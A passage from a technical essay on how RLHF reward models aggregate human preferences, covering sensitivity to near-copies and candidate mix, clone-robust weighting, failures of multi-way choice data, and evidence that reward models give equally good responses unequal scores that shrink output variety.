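for every response $y$ in the mix. The fitted scores get each response's overall win rate right, but they can be wrong about particular opponents as long as the errors cancel. If A, B and C are equally common, the fitted model predicts that A beats C 67% of the time, which is 12 points too high, and that A beats B 48% of the time, which is 12 points too low. If C becomes more common, these errors no longer cancel, and the scores have to change.

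### Average win rate and the Borda count

A response's *average win rate* is how often people prefer it to another response, averaged over all the responses in the dataset. By convention, its win rate against itself is one half. If annotators compare every pair equally often and the reward model can give each response any score, the model ranks responses by their average win rate.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show this for the usual loss with a penalty on large scores. If there are $m$ responses and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, the fitted scores satisfy

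$$\text{AWR}(y) = \lambda\, r(y) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y'} \sigma(r(y) - r(y')).$$

The right side increases with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. Procaccia and colleagues credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with first noticing this link in 2023. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation without the penalty to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

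The Borda count, a voting rule, gives the same order. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to their last. If 100 people vote on the replies in the proportions above, B gets 120 points, A gets 115 and C gets 65. B wins, although A would beat either of the others in a two-way vote.

### Adding a third reply

The ranking of A and B depends on what else is in the dataset. The table includes a case with a *near-copy* of B, a response so similar to B that annotators value the two almost equally.

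| Responses in the dataset | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B | Predicted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 60% |
| A, B and C | 0.55 | 0.567 | 48% |
| A, B, C and a near-copy of B | 0.5625 | 0.55 | 51% |

The true chance that A beats B is 60% throughout. Adding the religious reply, C, gives B a higher score than A, because B beats C much more often than A does. Adding a second version of B gives A the higher score again, even though it adds no information about anyone's preferences.

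The near-copy matters only because it makes C a smaller part of the dataset. If $\gamma$ is C's share of the candidates, then for any proportions of A and B,

$$\text{AWR}(A) - \text{AWR}(B) = 0.1 - 0.35\,\gamma.$$

A leads if C makes up less than 2/7 (about 29%) of the candidates. The near-copy reduces C's share from a third to a quarter, and a near-copy of A would have had the same effect. A has a clear lead if the candidates come from a model that rarely offers religious comfort, say 2% of the time, but B leads if the developer makes sure that a third of the candidates offer it.

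The change of order when C appears is arguably an improvement rather than a reason not to widen coverage. Of the 40% who prefer B to A, more than half place C between the two, which suggests that they prefer B by a wide margin. None of the 60% who prefer A to B do so. Comparisons with C may therefore provide evidence about strength of preference that a direct comparison of A and B cannot. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring responses with broad acceptability over polarising ones, and fewer people rank B last than A or C. Critics object that the rule can reward bland responses over distinctive ones.

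The defence doesn't cover the near-copy, because a second version of B adds no information about people's preferences. The defence also assumes that C's share of the dataset is a sensible weight for the evidence C provides. With temperature sampling, that share depends mostly on what the model that wrote the candidates tends to produce. If river metaphors dominated a dataset as much as they dominated the metaphors about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, a metaphor's average win rate would mostly measure how often it beats river metaphors.

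Training the policy can magnify these changes. Suppose the reference model generates A and B equally often and the KL penalty $\beta$ is 0.5. If the scores come from the dataset with only A and B, the trained policy generates A 2.25 times as often as B. If they come from the dataset that also includes C, it generates A 0.87 times as often as B.

Repeated rounds of training can reverse the order again. If the reference model writes all three replies equally often, the policy trained on the scores for A, B and C writes C about 10% of the time. If a developer then collects comparisons of new candidates drawn from this policy, A will be ahead of B, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Munos and colleagues point out that developers need to relearn the reward model completely in each round because the distribution of responses shifts.

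The mix of candidates can't reverse every ranking. If everyone prefers one response to another, and each person's preferences are consistent, the preferred response wins at least as often as the other against every remaining candidate, so it has the higher average win rate in any mix that contains both. Reversals are most likely when people disagree about which of the two responses is better.

### When the reward model is too simple

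Even when everyone agrees, the choice of candidates can change the order of the scores if the reward model can't represent what people want. Suppose a reward model's score is the number of sentences in a reply times a single weight. Everyone prefers two sentences to one, and either to eleven. If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, the best fit is a weight of about −0.36 per sentence, because the comparisons with the eleven-sentence reply involve much larger differences in length. The one-sentence reply then scores higher than the two-sentence reply, although nobody prefers it. If the developer removes the eleven-sentence reply and refits the model, the weight becomes positive and the model orders the other two replies correctly.

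Halpern and colleagues discuss a proof by Ge and colleagues that reward models which are linear in fixed features can fail in this way for a wide family of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Later work extended the result to some richer models. Large neural networks can represent far more than one weight per sentence, so the size of the problem in practice is unclear. But shared parameters still link the scores these networks give, and a common kind of comparison can still dominate the fit.

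### Near-copies

Near-copies of a response may differ in wording, order or length. How many a dataset contains depends as much on how developers sampled and filtered the responses as on what people want. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but removing near-copies requires someone to decide how similar is too similar.

Procaccia and colleagues therefore ask for a method whose scores barely change when a near-copy arrives. They call a method *robust to approximate clones* if, for every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that adding a response within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one has two results:

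- No existing response's score changes by more than $\delta$.
- The scores of the new response and the one it resembles differ by at most $\delta$.

The definition assumes that the comparisons reflect the population's true preferences, so it concerns the method and not sampling error. Distance might be measured between embeddings.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method is not robust, and the grief example shows why. B's score is about 0.07 higher than A's without the near-copy, but about 0.05 lower with it. The gap changes by 0.12, so at least one of the scores must change by 0.06 or more. Making the near-copy more similar to B would not reduce this change, because the calculation already treats it as a perfect copy.

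They weight each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other candidate, and multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses. In their illustration, the possible responses are points in a unit square, and the dataset contains three of the corners.

| Response | Weight before | Weight after adding (0.9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
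| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The new response takes most of its weight from the one at (1, 1). Their combined weight is 0.42, not much more than the response at (1, 1) had alone, and the other weights change little. If people's preferences also change gradually with distance, adding a sufficiently close copy barely affects the loss or the scores. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust for this reason. The method ranks responses by a weighted average win rate, and it gives the same scores as the standard method when the candidates are evenly spread.

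Suppose A, B and C are each the nearest candidate to a third of the possible replies to the grieving user. If a near-copy of B is added, it shares B's third, while C keeps its own and B stays ahead of A.

### Testing the weights on descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The researchers built one dataset with extra near-copies and one without, then trained neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions. The standard method gave the highest average score to descriptions about romance without the extra near-copies, but to descriptions about art with them. The weighted method's averages for the three topics were roughly the same on both datasets.

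This result supports the theory under less ideal conditions, since the proof assumes that every pair is compared many times, and here each description appeared in only one comparison. But the experiment used a single prompt and no human annotators, and the researchers chose a case in which near-copies cause problems. They say the experiment doesn't show how common such cases are, and that ordinary answers to this prompt may be more balanced.

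The weights also depend on how the developer measures distance and which set of possible responses the calculation covers. For Paris, the researchers used a cube in the space of embeddings, and found similar results with other choices. Most points in the cube probably don't correspond to any sensible text. These choices can decide the ranking, since the formula for A and B also holds when $\gamma$ is C's weight. B leads if the embedding makes C the nearest candidate to a third of the space, but A leads if that share is only a quarter. The weights keep the order stable when near-copies are added, but they don't show which order is right.

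Weights also cannot restore a kind of response that is missing from the candidates. Procaccia and colleagues show that the weighted loss approximates the loss for a dataset of all possible responses, with each missing response replaced by its nearest candidate. So if every candidate is secular, each possible religious reply adds weight to the closest secular reply. This is equivalent to assuming that people feel the same way about both replies.

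### Choosing a favourite from more than two

Near-copies can do more damage when annotators pick one favourite from a longer list. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives each response in a candidate set $S$ the probability

$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{r(y')}}.$$

This formula implies *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that the ratio between the chances of two responses doesn't depend on which other responses are on the list. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, use an example to show the problem. If people are equally likely to choose "dog" or "cat", the formula gives each a chance of one half. Adding "feline" with the same score as "cat" lowers the chance of "dog" to a third. But people who prefer dogs would still choose "dog", so its chance should stay at one half.

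A reward model trained on such choices can give the wrong response the highest score. Suppose 60% of people like either of two near-identical responses and 40% like a third. When all three are on the list, the 60% split their choices evenly, so the probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. To match these, the model has to score the minority's response higher than each of the others by $\ln(0.4/0.3) \approx 0.29$. If annotators had compared the third response with just one of the others, the majority's response would have scored higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.

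Xu and colleagues prove a more general result for two kinds of response, assuming that each person likes only one kind and is indifferent among responses of that kind. If the model that writes the candidates produces the first kind with probability $\zeta$ and each list has $k$ responses, then the first kind's average share of the lists that contain both kinds is

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^k}{1 - \zeta^k - (1-\zeta)^k}.$$

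When $k$ is at least 3 and the share of people who like the first kind is below $F(\zeta)$, RLHF and direct preference optimisation both produce a policy that almost never writes that kind. For example, suppose 60% of people like the first kind, the model writes it 80% of the time, and lists have four responses. $F(\zeta)$ is then 66%, so the policy ends up writing what the minority likes. With pairs, $F(\zeta)$ is always 50%, so this doesn't happen when a majority likes the first kind.

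They also demonstrated the effect in an experiment with models from 2022 and 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5's answers tended to be brief, and GPT-4's were more informative. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. The trained reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs when each list had one answer from each model, but in fewer than 50% when each list had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

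The failure is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the age of the models. Three informative answers split 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the brief answer gets 30%. A rare religious reply among three secular ones would have the same advantage if 30% of people wanted it and the rest were indifferent among the secular replies. A developer might welcome a higher score for a neglected kind of response, but the size of the increase would depend on how many secular replies happened to be on the list.

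Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairs might be more robust, though they warn that this could have other flaws. The most obvious conversion records the favourite as beating each of the others, but it does not help. In the example with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the third response would beat the first in 40% of the lists and lose to it in 30%, so the fitted gap is again $\ln(0.4/0.3)$. Zhang and colleagues used this conversion to turn choices among four responses into training pairs, but their candidates were meant to be varied, which should reduce the problem. Asking annotators to rank the whole list would avoid the error here, because 60% of people would rank the first response above the third.

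According to Xu and colleagues, the flaw is not pronounced in standard reward models trained on real pairwise comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues show that some sensitivity to near-copies remains even then. Other training methods can fail badly with pairs. One is inclusive learning, which aims to make the policy reflect the diversity of people's preferences and uses the policy's own probabilities as scores. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that can be phrased in 10 ways and 40% prefer one that can be phrased in 100. The comparisons make each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the second. But the second idea has ten times as many phrasings, so the policy writes the first only 13% of the time.

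### Comparing responses without scores

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it predicts 60% for A against B no matter how common C is. With limited data, it will still be less accurate for rare pairs, and it has no more evidence than a reward model about responses that nobody compared.

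The policy then has to be trained without scores. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. In the grief example, such a policy always writes A, because A beats both B and C. This no longer depends on the mix of responses in the dataset, so making C more common or adding a copy of B doesn't change it. However, everyone gets the same reply, including the 45% of people who would rather have C. If no response beats all the others, the policy sometimes gives one response and sometimes another.

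Near-copies can change the result of this approach too, however close they are, although Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies don't. Munos and colleagues tested their method on text summarisation, where a language model judge preferred some versions of it to ordinary RLHF. They caution that a fair comparison is difficult, and they did not vary the mix of candidates.

Another option is to collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which Halpern and colleagues describe as common practice. In the grief example, the training data would then show A beating both B and C, and B beating C, so A would lead whatever C's share. But an 80% majority would count the same as a 55% one. Near-copies can still matter if majorities form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that each response has one win. Adding a copy of B gives A a second win and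 puts it in front.

### How much welfare can the wrong ranking cost?

A change in the ranking matters more if people end up with responses they value much less. Halpern and colleagues review work by Gölz and colleagues that measures this loss as *distortion*. Suppose each person assigns every response a value between 0 and 1. Distortion is the highest average value any policy could achieve, divided by the average value the trained policy achieves, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. A distortion of 3 would mean that people might get only a third of the value they could have had.

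The bounds depend on $\eta$, which describes how consistently people choose the response they value more. For large $\eta$, the worst-case distortion of Bradley–Terry reward learning without a KL penalty is at least about $\eta$ and at most of order $\eta^2$. For Nash learning it is at most about $\eta/2$, and no method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee less. The worst case covers both people's values and the pairs in the dataset, so the bounds account for the mix of candidates. They don't predict typical losses, which could be much smaller.

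Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons don't show how strongly people feel. If half the population prefers one reply to another by 10 points on the Bradley–Terry scale and the other half is indifferent, the first reply wins 75% of the time. It also wins 75% of the time if everyone prefers it by 1.1 points, although the average preference in the first population is 5 points. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can reliably recover a population's average scores from comparisons, even with only two responses and unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each annotator can be enough to distinguish such populations under some conditions.

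## Do reward models give equally good responses equal scores?

Existing reward models often give quite different scores to responses that people like about equally. This would do little harm if developers used the scores only to reject bad responses, but RLHF also trains the policy on score differences between good responses. Even a small difference can make one acceptable response very common and another very rare.

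### How a small gap becomes a large one

The formula given earlier for the best policy, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat{r}(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, follows from rewriting the quantity that RLHF maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat{r}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best choice. For any two responses, $Z(x)$ cancels:

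$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(\hat{r}(x,y_1) - \hat{r}(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

Suppose people like two replies to the grieving user equally, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. If the reward model scores one of them 0.5 higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds become $e^5 \approx 148$ to 1 in its favour. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same gap predicts only a 62% chance that people would prefer that reply in a comparison.

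In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that one reply beats another are $e$ raised to their score gap, so training raises those odds to the power $1/\beta$. The table shows the result for two replies that the reference model is equally likely to write.

| Predicted share preferring the first reply | Score gap | Policy's odds, β = 0.5 | Policy's odds, β = 0.1 | Policy's odds, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
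| 51% | 0.04 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.5 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.3 to 1 | 58 to 1 | 3,300 to 1 |

The KL penalty does little to stop a policy from always writing the higher-scoring of two equally good replies. If the two are equally likely under the reference model, dropping one adds only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.07 points of score when $\beta$ is 0.1. If their scores differ by 0.5, dropping the lower-scoring reply raises the average score by 0.25.

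These odds describe the optimum, and real training may stop well before it. The effect also depends on $\beta$ relative to the scale of the scores, so a value of 0.1 can be large for one reward model and small for another. Still, 0.1 isn't an unusually small setting, since *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 0.05 for most of its training runs.

Reward models would have to be very accurate to avoid the problem. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the scores of two equally good replies must differ by less than 0.07 to keep the odds between them below 2 to 1. Establishing this with 95% confidence by comparing the two replies directly would take about 3,200 judgments. A reward model pools evidence from similar pairs, so it may need far fewer judgments of each pair, but only if it generalises well.

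Accurate scores can also reduce variety. If 60% of people prefer secular comfort and 40% prefer religious comfort, the correct score gap is 0.41, and the policy writes the secular reply 58 times as often as the religious one. It would write the two in the proportions that people prefer only if $\beta$ were 1.

### Twenty-five judgments of each response

Jiang and colleagues tested whether reward model scores follow people's judgments when many answers are acceptable. For each of 50 queries from their open-ended set, they collected 25 ratings of each of 15 responses and 25 judgments of each of 10 response pairs, for a total of 12,500 pairwise labels. They compared the human averages with the scores of six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench.

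The table gives the rank correlations for pairs, where 1 would mean the reward model ranked the differences within pairs exactly as people did. The researchers repeated the calculation for pairs that many annotators called similar in quality and for pairs on which annotators disagreed.

| Reward model | All 500 pairs | 300 most similar pairs | 375 most disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.404 | 0.205 | 0.220 |
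| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 0.246 | 0.154 | 0.167 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.172 | 0.032 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 0.164 | 0.123 | 0.067 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 0.158 | 0.027 | 0.059 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 0.054 | −0.003 | −0.022 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models are less well calibrated when responses are similar in quality or when people disagree. But much of the drop in correlation would occur even if the reward models were equally accurate throughout. A correlation depends on how much of their variation two measures share, so it falls when one of them has a narrower range. For example, height predicts weight less well among people of similar height.

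Selecting disputed pairs narrows the range by construction. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ annotators prefer each response and $n$ is the total including ties, the study's measure of disagreement simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{|C_1 - C_2|}{2n}.$$

The most disputed pairs are therefore those with the most even vote. (A pair that all 25 annotators call a tie gets the same maximum value as a pair that splits them down the middle, so the measure can't tell indifference from conflict.)

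A standard formula estimates the effect of the narrower range. If the correlation is $\rho$ in the full set, and the standard deviation of the human scores in the subset is $u$ times as large as in the full set, we would expect a correlation in the subset of

$$\frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 + \rho^2 u^2}}.$$

If the net votes are normally distributed around zero, keeping the 75% of pairs closest to an even vote gives $u \approx 0.61$. The formula then predicts that the average correlation will fall from 0.20 to 0.12, compared with an observed fall to 0.10. For the 300 most similar pairs, the same reasoning predicts 0.10, and the observed figure was 0.09. The second prediction is rougher because the researchers selected those pairs by how many annotators called them similar, which may have narrowed the range less.

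Scores from ordinary language models support this explanation. Jiang and colleagues also scored responses by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The correlation for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.431 to 0.283 on the disputed pairs, close to the 0.278 the formula predicts. GPT-4o was an exception, because its correlation when asked to judge overall quality fell from 0.239 to 0.035, well below the predicted 0.15. So a narrower range probably accounts for most of the drop in the reward models' correlations, but not for every failure on disputed pairs.

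The correlations for all 500 pairs are more worrying than the drop. Five of the six were below 0.25, even though that set includes pairs with a clear favourite.

Correlation is also an indirect way to test for equal scores, because it doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the correlation unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as dividing $\beta$ by ten. If two responses are equally good, neither order is correct, so we need to measure the gap between their scores to find out whether a reward model treats them as equal.

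### Naming a colour of the rainbow

Malik and colleagues built a test that does use the gaps. RewardBench 2 includes a set of 102 prompts called Ties, each with several correct answers. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. A reward model has to meet two conditions:

- Every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.
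- The margin between the correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

Suppose a reward model scores "red" at 3.0, "violet" at 2.0, the other five colours in between, and "brown" at 1.5. It meets the first condition but not the second, because the correct answers' scores differ by up to 1.0, while the lowest of them is only 0.5 above "brown". The Ties score combines the two conditions.

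The 21 leading models in the 2025 results scored between 67.2 and 90.6 on Ties. The best model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2. Malik and colleagues also trained two reward models from Llama 3.1. The one with 8 billion parameters scored 76.4 and the one with 70 billion scored 88.3, so some failures may reflect limited general ability. Newer models may do better.

Even a reward model with a perfect score could make the policy lose most of its variety. If "brown" scored 0.5 instead of 1.5, the margin would be 1.5 and the reward model would pass both conditions. But with $\beta$ at 0.1, the gap of 1.0 between "red" and "violet" would multiply their odds by about 22,000, and a user would almost never see "violet". The second condition only ensures that training pushes harder towards correct answers than towards particular correct ones, which is the purpose Malik and colleagues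 give for it. A test of variety would have to compare the spread of scores among correct answers with $\beta$.

Success on Ties may not carry over to longer, open-ended responses either. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 83.2 on Ties, but its scores barely correlated with people's preferences in the *Artificial Hivemind* data. A reward model can do well on Ties by recognising which short answers are right, whereas for the open-ended queries it must judge how much people like responses that all answer the question.

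Developers also have little incentive to improve Ties scores if they judge reward models by standard benchmarks. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on tasks that included mathematics and coding. Average RewardBench 2 scores correlated with performance on these tasks at 0.87, but Ties scores correlated less strongly. The researchers explain that the tasks don't directly require the skill Ties tests.

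### When the best style depends on the request

Sometimes responses are equally good only until a user says more about what they want. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models then change their ranking. Zhou and Li generated four responses to each of 1,097 prompts, varying formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models then wrote a more specific prompt to suit each response. In one new version of a question about armed robbery, the user wants a precise legal definition, which suits a short, formal response. In another, the user wants an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a long, casual one.

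The best of 24 reward models picked the intended response from the four about 49% of the time. A model that always gave the same response the highest score would get 25%, because each response is the right answer to exactly one of the four specific prompts. A model that followed the request in a third of cases, and favoured that same response in the rest, would get 50%. The best model's result is roughly what we would expect from this mixture, although real errors need not divide so neatly. Two models trained with direct preference optimisation scored 31% and 30%, not far above the 25% from always favouring one response.

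Language models wrote the prompts and did most of the quality control, and people checked a fifth of the instances, so some of the intended answers may be debatable. Debatable answers are unlikely to explain a 50% error rate, though.

If a reward model favours long, formal responses even when the user asks for something casual, it probably also favours them when the user states no preference, and so gives equally good responses unequal scores. RMGAP doesn't measure this directly. It counts equal scores as a failure, which is right when the prompt makes one response clearly better. Scoring the four responses against the original, less specific prompt would be a useful test, since a well-calibrated reward model should give all four similar scores unless people actually prefer some of them.

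### Mistaking a divided vote for a clear winner

A reward model can also mistake disagreement for a strong preference. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Both datasets had previously been released with only combined labels. Annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight.

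Most of the disagreement seems to have been genuine. In the samples of these pairs that the researchers examined, the amount of detail contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift had answers of 356 and 53 words. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

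The table covers Bradley–Terry reward models trained from Llama 3 8B, an older small model, in two ways. One version learned from the majority's choice for each pair, and the other from every annotator's choice. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to whichever response it scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
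|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Annotators disagreed | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |

On MultiPref, the reward models were about as confident when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every label lowered confidence by similar amounts for both kinds of pair, so it still didn't separate them. Confidence was lower for ties, but still above 0.5. The probabilities always refer to the higher-scoring response, so they can't fall below 0.5, and even small random errors push the average up. These errors affect the policy in the same way whether or not they are random. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a probability of 0.58 gives odds of 25 to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring response.

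Some researchers have responded by predicting a range of scores instead of one number. *Diverging Preferences* trains on all the labels and models how much people's judgments of a response vary. This improved the detection of disagreement by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further by making no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Its model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a possible score. Repeating this gives many scores for the same response, and these form more separate peaks when annotators disagree more.

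This helps a developer find disputed responses, but it doesn't by itself keep them in the policy's output. Wang and colleagues average the sampled scores into a single reward for standard RLHF. If two responses have averages 0.5 apart, the odds are still 148 to 1, however wide the distributions. They also try scoring responses by a cautious lower estimate, which improves some decisions but would tend to penalise a response that some people love and others dislike. The religious reply to the grieving user could easily be such a response.

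### Three possible causes

Unequal scores for equally good responses could come from gaps in the data, annotators' preferences, or the way training handles ties, and each cause has a different remedy.

If a preference dataset lacks a kind of response, the data may not determine how a reward model scores that kind against an equally good one, as with the weight on religious comfort earlier. None of the tests in this section isolates the effect of missing responses, because none compares reward models trained with and without a particular kind of response. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two preference mixtures and found that each helped with different skills, but the mixtures differed in many ways besides coverage. The low correlations in *Artificial Hivemind* could come from missing responses or from several other faults.

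Annotators may also prefer text that feels familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), named after a prompting method for producing more varied responses, reports this tendency in preference data and calls it *typicality bias*. Even a slight bias could matter. Suppose a response's score is its true quality $q$ plus a small bonus, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, for being probable under the reference model. The best policy is then proportional to

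$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, so if the reference model writes one of two equally good replies 49 times as often as the other, the trained policy writes it 2,401 times as often. The bias would be hard to notice in the data, because if one of two equally good replies were twice as probable as the other, people would choose it only 51.7% of the time. More coverage wouldn't remove the bias, because the bias affects comparisons in which both replies are present.

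The perplexity scores in *Artificial Hivemind* fit this account but don't establish it. Jiang and colleagues tested 56 language models, whose scores correlated with people's pairwise preferences at 0.31 to 0.46. These correlations were higher than those for five of the six reward models. If higher scores mean more probable text, as their use as quality ratings implies, people tended to prefer text to which language models assign higher probability. But that text may also be clearer or more accurate. Isolating a taste for familiarity requires comparing responses of equal quality that differ in probability.

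The training objective can create score gaps between equally good responses even if the data include every kind of response and annotators have no bias. The Bradley–Terry model can represent a tie by giving two responses the same score, but the usual loss requires each pair to have a winner and a loser. For a single comparison, the loss keeps falling as the winner's score moves further above the loser's, so the scores become equal only if other comparisons have the opposite effect. If four annotators choose at random between two equally good replies, they split evenly just 37.5% of the time. Otherwise, a majority label records one reply as the winner even though neither is better. Wang and colleagues' model has a similar problem when it learns from preferences alone, because its training targets place every winner one point above the loser, however narrow the preference.

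*Diverging Preferences* has the best evidence for this cause. The two versions of each reward model learned from the same pairs and differed only in whether annotators' choices were combined, so neither missing responses nor a preference for familiar text can explain the difference. On MultiPref, combining the choices raised the average confidence on ties from 0.580 to 0.663. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a pair at 0.580 corresponds to policy odds of 25 to 1, and a pair at 0.663 to about 870 to 1. The experiment doesn't show why some confidence remained when the reward model learned from every choice. The 0.16 improvement from predicting a distribution is harder to interpret, because that method changed both the labels and the form of the score.

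The last step in the argument, that unequal scores make a policy's responses less varied, rests mainly on the mathematics. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models but measured their performance on nine benchmark tasks, not how varied their responses were. Jiang and colleagues found the repetition described earlier in finished models, but don't establish whether it comes from pretraining data, preference training or something else. Unequal scores are a plausible cause of that repetition, but these studies don't show how much of it is due to them.

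## Can models generate a wider set of candidates?

Models can generate much wider candidate sets than they usually do, and the simplest effective method is to ask one model for several different responses in a single prompt. In the main experiment on this method, policies trained on the wider sets learned to express values that policies trained on ordinary sets mostly failed to learn. The method still misses many acceptable responses, and it can produce caricatures and weaker writing.

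### More randomness and more models

Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more likely. A word with probability $p$ at a temperature of 1 has a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$ at temperature $T$. Suppose one early word decides whether a reply to the grieving user is religious, and 2% of replies are religious at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 1.5, 7% are religious.

The same temperature applies to all the other words in the reply. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the model gives 99% to one suitable next word and divides the remaining 1% equally among 1,000 unsuitable ones. At 1.5, the chance of an unsuitable word is 32%, and the reply becomes incoherent. Developers can therefore raise the temperature only a little, which mostly adds variety in wording. This would explain why Zhang and colleagues at Meta found no steady rise in the coverage of values. *Generative Monoculture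 in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) had already found that simple changes to sampling or prompting did not restore enough variety in book reviews and code.

Adding models makes the responses more varied in style and ability, but, as calculated earlier, it supplies a missing kind of response only if the new models write that kind more often. In the Meta experiment, a pool of 21 models did only slightly better than a single model.

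### Several responses from one prompt

Zhang and colleagues propose *negatively correlated sampling*, which means generating candidates together so that each response makes others of the same kind less likely. They prompted the model with "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", followed by a formatting instruction. Unlike in independent sampling, the model's input includes the first response when it writes the second, so it can write something different. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this: asking for all the candidates in one pass, or asking for them one at a time while showing the model the earlier ones.

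GPT-4o's replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" no longer all agreed. Two welcomed the break and two steered the user back to the task. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B changed less, with all four replies still approving of a break.

On average across the 21 models, the share of four-response sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented response rose from 30% to 53%. The prompt mentions neither kind of value. If traditional responses were equally likely on every prompt, reaching 60% would take about 23 independently drawn responses.

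Negative correlation between draws isn't enough to explain these increases, so the instruction must also have made the models write traditional responses more often overall. Suppose a model writes a traditional response to some prompt with probability $m$. Four independent draws include at least one with probability $1-(1-m)^4$. If the draws are correlated but each still has probability $m$, the chance of at least one is no more than $\min(4m, 1)$. This limit is at most about 1.46 times the independent figure, a maximum reached at $m = 0.25$. Correlation alone could therefore raise coverage from 15% to at most 22%, and from 30% to at most 44%. Both observed figures are higher than these limits.

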